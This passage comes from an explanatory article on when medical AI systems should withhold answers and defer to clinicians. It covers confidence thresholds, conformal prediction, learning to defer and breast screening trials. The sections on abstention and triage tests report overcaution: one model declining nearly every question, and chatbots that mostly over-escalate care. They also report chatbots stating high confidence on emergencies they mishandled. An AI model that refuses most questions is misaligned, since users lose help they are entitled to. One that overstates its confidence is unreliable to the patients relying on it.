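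This calculation assumes the probabilities are right. If 2% of the 700 "normal" patients had the disease, the system would miss 14 of them at a cost of 1,400, whereas having a clinician read all 700 would cost 700. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed a system that knows the true probabilities, which real systems usually don't. It cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Clinicians also make mistakes, which raises the cost of deferring, as the next section explains.

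### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Hospitals may disagree about how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one, so researchers often show how a model performs at every confidence threshold. They rank the test cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, then plot the error rate among the answered cases (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage).

Suppose a model gets three of ten cases wrong, and these rank sixth, ninth and tenth in confidence. If it answers all ten, its error rate is 30%. If it withholds its three least confident answers, one of the remaining seven is wrong, an error rate of 14%. If it withholds its five least confident answers, the rest are all correct. A useful curve of error rate against coverage (the share of cases answered) falls like this as coverage falls. A flat curve means confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, and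 a curve that rises as coverage falls means the more confident answers are wrong more often than the less confident ones.

Withholding answers usually brings diminishing returns. In a choice between two diagnoses, a well-calibrated model's least confident answers are right about half the time, so withholding two of them removes about one error. Once the model reaches answers with 90% confidence, it has to withhold about ten to remove one error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and withheld answers equals the rejection threshold.

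Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, tested withholding uncertain answers with two networks that sorted brain MRI images into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Their accuracy was 0.962 and 0.964 when they answered every case, and about 0.980 for both when they withheld answers on the least certain 5%.

The test set had 1,112 images, so withholding answers on 5% of them sends about 56 to a radiologist. The networks got around 40 images wrong in total, and about half of those were among the 56. This uses the radiologist's time efficiently, since the networks were wrong on more than a third of the deferred images. But the other half of the errors were still reported as ordinary answers.

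Sharma had planned to test unfamiliar images as well but had none available, so the study shows only how deferral works on images like those in training. An early version scored 98.9% because near-identical images appeared in both the training and test sets. Sharma fixed this, but the dataset doesn't identify patients, so different images of the same person may still appear in both sets and inflate the result.

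Deferral did much less for safety in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, which tested a model on images of the digestive tract after a change in resolution. Accuracy rose from 0.683 when the model answered every case to 0.852 when it answered only the most confident 25%, but most of the gain came from recognising normal images. Sensitivity among the answered cases was only 0.611, so the model missed 39% of the abnormal images it answered, despite passing three-quarters of all images to an expert. The researchers conclude that the method reliably sorts out the confidently normal cases. That conclusion is hard to accept for a system that would send patients home, because the model had confidently labelled every abnormality it missed as normal. When training and test images instead came from a random split of the same collection, the most confident 25% of answers were all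 correct.

### Several networks, or one network several times

These curves depend on a good measure of uncertainty. The simplest is a network's own softmax confidence, but a single network can be confident for a bad reason. Another option is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities and treats disagreement as a sign of doubt.

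One way to measure the doubt is entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is evenly spread:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Suppose two networks both give a 95% probability of glioma and 5% of meningioma, two kinds of brain tumour. Their average is the same, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. If one network instead gives 95% for glioma and the other 95% for meningioma, the average is 50% for each and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits in both cases, so the disagreement can't be detected from either one alone.

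Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and average the results. Sharma used 20 runs. In an earlier attempt, the network learned to output its own confidence as an extra number. This failed because the number soon became almost the same for every image, whether the network's answer was right or wrong.

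Neither method guarantees that an unfamiliar image will cause disagreement. If all the networks in an ensemble have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, they will give the same wrong answer. With dropout, the runs are even more alike. In Sharma's networks, dropout was in the final classifier, so all 20 runs probably started from the same description of the image. The study gives no risk-coverage curve for the networks' ordinary confidence scores, so it can't show that 20 runs were better than one. Out-of-distribution scores, described earlier, are a separate check for unfamiliar images.

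### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction lists one or more possible diagnoses for each patient and guarantees how often the list includes the right one, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The developer first chooses a target, such as 90%, and takes 99 labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on. Each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. For n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

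If the threshold is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for normal and 10% for pneumothorax, it lists pneumonia and normal.

The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the right diagnosis. Researchers call this 90% the coverage, a term they also use for the share of cases a system answers.

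A system can use these lists to decide when to defer, for example by answering only when the list has one diagnosis. But the 90% applies to all lists together and may not hold for those with one diagnosis. Suppose a test has two possible results, and the system lists both for 20 of 100 patients. Those 20 lists can't be wrong, so the ten permitted misses must all be among the other 80 patients. The system's answers are then wrong 12.5% of the time, not 10%.

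The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the held-out ones. Suppose 10% of the held-out patients were ill, and the lists included the right diagnosis for 95% of the healthy patients but only 45% of the ill ones. Overall, the lists included the right diagnosis for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of patients, which is the guaranteed rate. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, that rate falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though the model and the images are no different. A new scanner can cause the same problem by lowering the probability that the model gives to the right diagnosis.

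*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found in experiments that the guarantee held on familiar test images, but not after a change in the images or in how common each diagnosis was. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease whose lists of possible answers were meant to include the right one for 90% of patients. The lists did so for 97% of patients in the original population but only 22% to 25% in a new one. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients, so their output looked certain but was wrong about three times in four.

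That study suggests using such a drop as an immediate warning that a model is outside its valid range. But a hospital can calculate the figure only once it knows the patients' true diagnoses, which may take months.

If a hospital knows how common each diagnosis is among its patients, for instance from past records, it can weight the held-out cases to match. In the example, it would give the ill patients half the total weight and recalculate the threshold. The lists would get longer, but they would include the right diagnosis 90% of the time again. This works only if each disease looks the same in the hospital's patients as it does in the held-out cases.

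*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes a method for when the images change and no new labels are available. It uses the model's own guesses in place of the correct labels and adds a safety margin to the threshold. This reduced the loss of coverage on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, again with longer lists, but the researchers didn't test it on medical images. Neither method helps a patient whose disease isn't among the model's classes, because no list can include it.

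### Withholding answers can widen gaps between patients

A conformal guarantee is an average, so a system can meet it and still do badly for one group of patients. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that a guarantee across all patients doesn't imply one for each subgroup. Ordinary confidence thresholds have a similar problem, and withholding more answers can make it worse.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five collections of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models withheld more answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained much less. In one text task, withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap from 12 points to 20. In a task with photographs of faces,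 the worst group's accuracy fell.

One of the five was a collection of 156,848 chest radiographs, which the model checked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). As with the pneumothorax images described earlier, a model can rely on the chest tube used for treatment and then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. As the model withheld more answers, accuracy for the group it did worst on rose slightly and then fell.

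To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Withholding uncertain answers removes those with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, this removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and if the curve is centred below zero, it removes a larger share of the right ones. The table shows three such groups, each with margins that have a standard deviation of 1, when a system withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1.

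| Average margin | Accuracy with all answers | Share still answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap between the first two groups widens from 24 points to 27, even though both benefit. The third group gets worse answers than before.

Training the model to do well on the group where it performs worst largely solved the problem in these experiments, although small gaps remained on the radiographs. The method requires the developer to know each training patient's group. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that popular methods for narrowing accuracy gaps between groups can make the uncertainty estimates worse, in tests on brain tumours, skin lesions and Alzheimer's disease.

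Withholding uncertain answers can work badly for rare diseases, as it can for small groups. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use intensive-care records and chest X-rays to look for 25 conditions. The best basic model had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered every case, but an average of 0.705 across different levels of coverage (the share of cases it answered), so withholding uncertain answers made the remaining ones worse. The model's overall calibration looked good because large errors on individual conditions, especially rare ones, hardly affected the average. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC to 0.764 but made overall calibration worse.

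These figures cover only the answers a system gives. If a model has low confidence on most patients with a rare condition, it may defer those it would have classified correctly and answer only for those it misses. The AUROC of its answers would then fall, even though many of the ill patients would have reached a doctor. A hospital should therefore count missed cases among all its patients as well as among those the model answered for. It also has to monitor how doctors react to withheld answers. Clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) missed more cases after the AI abstained than they did without AI, which a later section discusses.

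### How sure is a language model?

Developers can ask a language model to state its confidence, but the number is often of little use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's consumer health service how urgently patients needed care and how confident it was. Its average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Even this small difference seems to have come from some cases being easier than others, because confidence didn't predict which answers to the same case were right.

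*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that the chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 emergencies that they failed to treat as emergencies. Withholding every answer rated below "high" would therefore have prevented none of those 23 errors.

Software can also read the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. But Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that these are probabilities of the next piece of text, not of a diagnosis. For example, the model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", although they mean the same thing. Tang and Chen added a component that scores a fixed list of possible answers directly. The gap between confidence and accuracy was up to about ten times smaller than in a text-generating version of the same model,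 with similar accuracy on most tasks. The new version also had more detailed training, which may explain some of the improvement. The approach can't be used for open-ended text such as a summary, because there is no list of answers to score.

When a model answers in free text, software can ask it the same question several times and check whether the replies agree. The software groups replies that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups, which researchers call semantic entropy. If nine of ten replies mean "heart attack" and one means "indigestion", the semantic entropy is 0.47. If the replies split four, three and three among three diagnoses, it is 1.57, and the system should probably defer. Generating ten replies takes ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes an additional step.

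Withholding an answer when a model's repeated replies disagree fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma emergency 25 times and asked for one of four letters. It chose a wrong letter every time. When the researchers let it answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. The answer that repeated replies agree on can therefore depend on how the developer asks the question.

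### Tests in which declining or escalating is right

Most medical exams for language models give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that also checks whether models decline to answer when they are uncertain. Even very accurate models often failed to do so. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than altering the questions did, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. A developer can easily add such an option but has to check how often the model uses it, because a model that declines nearly every question, as Ovis did, avoids errors but is useless.

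For a chatbot that advises the public, the safe response is often to send the person to a doctor or an emergency department. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot in January on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

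ChatGPT Health was widely reported to have recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's supplement shows that this figure is based on 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care every time. The failure rate across both sets is 17%, so the 51.6% figure reflects performance on those two conditions more than on emergencies in general.

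The crisis message for people at risk of suicide was also unreliable. In one case, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 versions of this case that left out laboratory results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them.

The test's instructions required a single letter and told ChatGPT Health to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models to see how much these instructions mattered. On the emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original instructions. They did so 50% of the time when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and allowed free text, and 21% of the time when they had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

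In every free-text failure, the scorers put the recommendation in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these answers told the patient to seek care the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor on the telephone might well do the same, and the clinician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 of them safe. But deferring this way leaves the next step to a sick person, who may not own a glucose meter or may fall asleep before checking. These tests all ended too early in the conversation to show what would happen.

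The study didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so it doesn't refute the original result. It does show that a single failure rate means little unless readers also know the instructions used in the test.

The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study leaned strongly towards caution. Of their 786 errors, 763 were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed. Some of those may not be real errors, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The other 23 errors came in 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%) and advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Their explanations often mentioned a severe decline but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

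Chow's rule helps to judge this caution. If a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless visit does 5, and the chatbot can't ask anyone else, it should send a patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 5%. At a 10% chance, nine of every ten visits would be needless, but the advice would still be right. A needless visit does more harm when the emergency department is crowded, because other patients wait longer. If that harm rose from 5 to 25, the cut-off would rise to 20%, and it would be wrong to send a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency.

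## Can a system learn which cases a clinician would read better?

A system can learn to some extent which cases a clinician would read better, using past cases where clinicians tended to be right and the AI wrong. It can then hand similar cases to a clinician. This has improved accuracy in studies on stored images, but there is little evidence from live patients. The method also works only on cases like those the system learned from, so it can't replace a check for unfamiliar inputs.

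### When the clinician can be wrong too

A case that is hard for the model, such as a thin pneumothorax hidden behind a rib, may also be hard for the clinician. The model's uncertainty is therefore not enough to identify the cases a clinician would read better. It was enough in the previous section only because we applied Chow's rule on the assumption that the clinician is always right.

Norwegian data suggest that this overlap is common in breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, so these figures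 exaggerate the overlap, but they still suggest the AI does worse on cancers that radiologists miss.

To see how this affects deferral, take the same costs as before: 100 for a missed disease, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a clinician's reading. Suppose the clinician now misses one diseased case in ten but raises no false alarms, and their reading replaces the model's answer. Deferring a patient with probability p of disease then costs 1 for the reading plus 0.1 × 100p for the possible miss, or 1 + 10p.

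- Deferring is better than answering "normal" when 1 + 10p is less than 100p, which means p is above about 1.1%.
- Deferring is better than answering "disease" when 1 + 10p is less than 5(1 − p), which means p is below about 27%.

With a clinician who was always right, the range for deferring was 1% to 80%. The upper limit falls so far because missing a disease carries a large penalty. At a probability of 50%, the model is as unsure as it can be, but it should still answer "disease". The average penalty for that answer is 2.5, compared with 6 for deferring, because the clinician will sometimes wrongly dismiss the disease.

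Sending all 1,000 patients from the previous section to the clinician now costs about 1,714 instead of 1,000. A model that must always answer costs 1,290, so it is now better than the clinician rather than worse. Using the model and deferring only the 250 patients with a 10% probability still has the lowest cost, at 665.

The range also depends on the kind of case. If the clinician misses half of the diseased patients in some group, such as patients with very small tumours, deferring is worthwhile only between 2% and about 7%. A single pair of thresholds can't be right for both groups, so the system needs an estimate of how well a clinician would do on each case.

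### Training the diagnosis and the handover together

In learning to defer, that estimate comes from past cases for which the developer has the correct diagnosis y and a clinician's own reading m. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions on them. A classifier h(x) gives a diagnosis for the image x, and a rejector r(x) decides who answers, with 0 for the classifier and 1 for the clinician. If every error costs the same, the aim is to minimise:

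L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. The formula therefore counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the clinician's errors on the cases the classifier hands over. A developer can add a penalty for each handover to account for the clinician's time.

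Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer when the clinician's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely diagnosis. For example, the model should answer if it gives its top diagnosis a 60% probability and clinicians are right on 55% of such cases, but it should defer if those figures are 90% and 97%. Clinicians may do better partly because they know things the image doesn't show, such as the patient's history.

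L is hard to minimise directly. Networks learn through many tiny adjustments to their internal numbers, and a tiny adjustment usually changes neither the diagnosis nor who gives it. The number of errors then stays the same, which gives no indication of which way to adjust. Developers instead use a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that is easier to minimise and should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class in the softmax. If q_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis and q_defer is the probability it gives to deferring, the loss for one case is:

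−log q_y − 1(m = y) · log q_defer

Training teaches the network to predict the diagnosis in every case. If the clinician got the case right, training also rewards the network for raising the probability of "defer".

Suppose 70% of radiographs of a certain kind show pneumonia and 30% are normal, and clinicians read 80% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the outputs for pneumonia, normal and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44% after scaling to add up to 100%. "Defer" is the largest, which is correct because clinicians are right 80% of the time and a prediction of pneumonia would be right only 70% of the time.

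This agreement holds in general, and researchers call a surrogate with this property consistent. The proof covers the best possible solution for the kind of cases in the training data, but it doesn't show that a real network trained on limited data will find that solution.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, train another model to predict when clinicians are right, and compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can be worse. In their example, the clinician reads the larger of two patient groups perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to handle both groups. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to all the patients and does badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the clinician.

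Specialising like this makes the system less safe in one respect, because the classifier may be poor at the cases meant for clinicians. A hospital couldn't safely let it answer those cases when no clinician was free, and it would also do badly on any that the rejector kept by mistake.

Many hospitals couldn't use joint training anyway, because they buy finished models they can't retrain. In the two-stage form of learning to defer, the diagnostic model stays fixed and the developer trains only the rejector. This avoids making the diagnostic model worse at some cases, but it also prevents the model from adapting to the clinician's weaknesses.

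The model's uncertainty is still useful in deciding which cases to defer to a clinician. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. On chest X-rays with possible pleural effusion, the combined method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learning to defer alone. Both scored 0.96 on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct.

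### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a well-known two-stage system that Google and DeepMind researchers built. CoDoC uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to choose between that model's opinion and the usual clinical workflow. The researchers tested it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening.

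The breast cancer test used mammograms from a UK screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. Compared with that workflow, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Two readers with arbitration are a harder baseline to beat than a single reader.

The test used stored mammograms and radiologists' existing opinions, so no radiologist received a case that CoDoC had chosen for them. Google DeepMind (2023) itself called the medical settings "hypothetical". CoDoC also relies on confidence scores, which can be as high for an unfamiliar image as for an ordinary one.

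*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied a similar idea to liver scarring on CT. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by between 73.7% and 92.0%. Learning to defer is most useful in cases like this, where the clinician and the model are good at different things.

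### A test on radiologists' own readings

Most research on learning to defer, including Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment, has used simulated clinicians. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe their study, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, as the first to test the method on medical images with real readings by radiologists.

The researchers used 324 chest radiographs that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help, and looked at 14 findings. They tried the usual two-stage choice between the AI and an unaided radiologist, and a version that could also defer to a radiologist who is shown the AI's output.

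| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists shown the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Classic deferral, best version | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional AI guidance, best version | 97.5% |

Classic deferral did no better than the AI alone. The version with three options did much better while deferring 38.2% of cases. Its best rejector was a small network, trained with a simple loss, that predicts whether each reader will be right. A rejector trained with a formal surrogate loss, a type that has mathematical guarantees, reached at most 94.4%. Those guarantees apply to an ideal solution, which may differ greatly from what a network learns from 324 images.

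A rejector that received only the name of the finding, and no image, also scored 97.5%, which makes the result less impressive. Such a rejector can learn that radiologists are better at one finding and the AI at another, but it can't tell an easy radiograph from a hard one. A hospital could replace it with a list that assigns each of the 14 findings to either the radiologist or the AI. Giving the small network general features of the image lowered its accuracy to between 93% and 94%.

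A rejector that goes only by the finding's name defers the same findings on every radiograph. A radiologist would therefore still have to open every image, even though the system had deferred only 38% of the questions.

It is also unclear why classic deferral did so badly. It could have learned a similar list, choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist for each finding. Sun and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, learning chance patterns in a fairly small dataset. But the version with three options learned from the same images and had a harder choice to make, so its large gain needs to be repeated on new data.

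The researchers repeated the experiment on two larger collections of chest radiographs, where classic deferral did beat the baselines. It reached 95.0% on one, compared with 91.0% for the best baseline, and 95.3% on the other, compared with 94.0%. The version with three options reached 98.8% and 96.9%. These collections had no readings by radiologists with AI help, so the researchers simulated them, along with the AI's answers, by reversing correct answers at a rate set for each finding. This makes a blurred radiograph no harder than a sharp one, so the simulation can't show what happens when the AI and the radiologist struggle with the same image.

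The real readings have a different limitation. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their opinions into one imaginary expert. A hospital defers to whoever is on duty, and that person may be weak where the pooled group was strong. Pooling hides these differences between clinicians, which would matter if the method were used at night, as the researchers suggest, because the available clinician may not be the right specialist.

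Accuracy is also a poor measure of safety here. If a finding is present on 5% of radiographs, always answering "absent" is 95% accurate. For now, the study is better evidence that AI help should depend on the finding than that a system can recognise which patients need a radiologist.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening is a natural place to try deferral. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. Deferral could therefore save a lot of routine work, and a system could learn from the many independent readings these programmes have collected.

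In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a simple form of deferral on German mammograms. They set two thresholds on the AI's score instead of training a rejector. The AI cleared mammograms below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one, and a radiologist read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds based on the combined results of the AI and the radiologists, so the radiologists' abilities affected the division of work.

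The table shows the results at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two together were better than either alone, because the AI did better than radiologists on the mammograms it was confident about. It correctly cleared 63% of all the mammograms without a radiologist.

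The simulation left out interval cancers, so its 100% sensitivity means that it found every cancer that double reading had found. This matters for deferral because the simulation can't show whether the AI also misses cancers that both radiologists missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. The AI's manufacturer, Vara, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

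Vara's software then went into routine use in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the software, and 5.7 when neither did. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram harmless but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning prompting them to look again. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

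Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so PRAIM tested AI assistance, not deferral. But it does give some idea of what deferral would have missed. In the group where radiologists used the software, they found 20 cancers among about 155,000 mammograms tagged "normal", which is about 1% of the cancers found in this group. Deferral could have missed more, because the radiologists could see the tag and spent less time on these mammograms, typically 16 seconds instead of 30.

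Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But this calculation counts only cancers that somebody found. The researchers need another two to three years of follow-up to learn how many women with a "normal" tag developed an interval cancer.

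PRAIM also didn't assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for the mammograms tagged "normal" and switched to another program for the rest. Radiologists who used the software recalled more women for further tests than those who didn't use it (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4). After the researchers corrected statistically for how radiologists chose when to use the software, the adjusted rate was slightly lower with it than without it (37.4, against 38.3).

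The Swedish MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women. Its AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
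|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports a trial in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

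MASAI is the best evidence that an AI score can safely be used to decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. It doesn't show that a score can be used to decide which mammograms need no radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The higher sensitivity probably came from the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas, since having fewer people read a mammogram is unlikely to find more cancers.

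A Spanish trial went further and left low-risk mammograms to the AI alone. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares two reading strategies on the same mammograms from 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI strategy, the software cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, exceeding the trial's limit.

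Two radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI had cleared, so the trial shows some of what deferral missed. *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, OncoDaily's summary of the trial, reports that the AI cleared 19,917 mammograms, with 11 known cancers among them. Radiologists reading with AI help missed another 13 cancers that standard reading found, but the AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed. Clearing a mammogram without a radiologist can save work but can't find a cancer, so the whole gain in detection came from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI help. That gain more than made up for the 11 cancers missed among the cleared mammograms.

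The AI strategy, used alone, would have wrongly given those 11 women the all-clear. A programme that wanted the extra detection without this risk could use AI and still have a radiologist read every mammogram, though this would take more work. England is now gathering much more evidence on AI in screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that a new trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

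### Unfamiliar cases can mislead the rejector too

The main weakness of learning to defer is that the rejector is itself a trained model. It often uses the same image as the diagnostic model, or that model's score, so an unfamiliar case can mislead both.

In the earlier softmax example, a chest classifier with no output for tumours labelled a lung tumour as pneumonia with 97% confidence. If the rejector has learned that radiologists are right on 92% of radiographs that look like pneumonia, it will let the classifier answer, because 97% is higher than 92%. A radiologist might have recognised the tumour at once, but the rejector could not have learned this because its training data contained no tumours. The ideal rule would defer the case, since the classifier has no chance of being right. The rejector fails to defer it because both of its estimates come from other kinds of case.

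A new scanner can shift every score, and with deferral this changes who reads the scan. If the AI clears every mammogram below a fixed score and the new machine lowers the scores, some mammograms that need a radiologist will not get one. If the machine raises the scores, radiologists will get far more mammograms than planned. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a shift that required new thresholds when Google's mammography AI ran on live cases at 12 sites in the UK.

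A software update can also change which patients get a second reader. In the Norwegian comparison, the older version of the AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would have read more of those cancers after the update. An update that gave fewer cancers the top score would leave more of them with only one reader.

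Clinicians change as well. A rejector trained on the readings of experienced breast radiologists will overestimate a new colleague's accuracy and hand over cases that the colleague reads badly. The recorded readings come from clinicians who saw the full mix of patients. After deployment, clinicians see mostly the cases that are difficult for the AI, and may see its output too, which can change how they read, as the next section discusses.

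Deferral gives an attacker another target. In a system that clears low-scoring scans, someone who wants to hide a disease only has to push the score below the threshold, and no radiologist will read the scan. An attacker could instead overwhelm clinicians by making the system defer every case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on making both one-stage and two-stage learning to defer more robust to attacks.

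A hospital can reduce the risk by checking for unfamiliar images before the rejector runs and sending any that are flagged to a clinician. This should catch a knee radiograph or a badly damaged file. It is much less likely to catch the lung tumour, because detectors do poorly on unlisted diseases. MASAI's division of work is safer for such cases, because one radiologist still reads the images even if a misleading score removes the second reading.

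## Do clinicians catch the errors that reach them?

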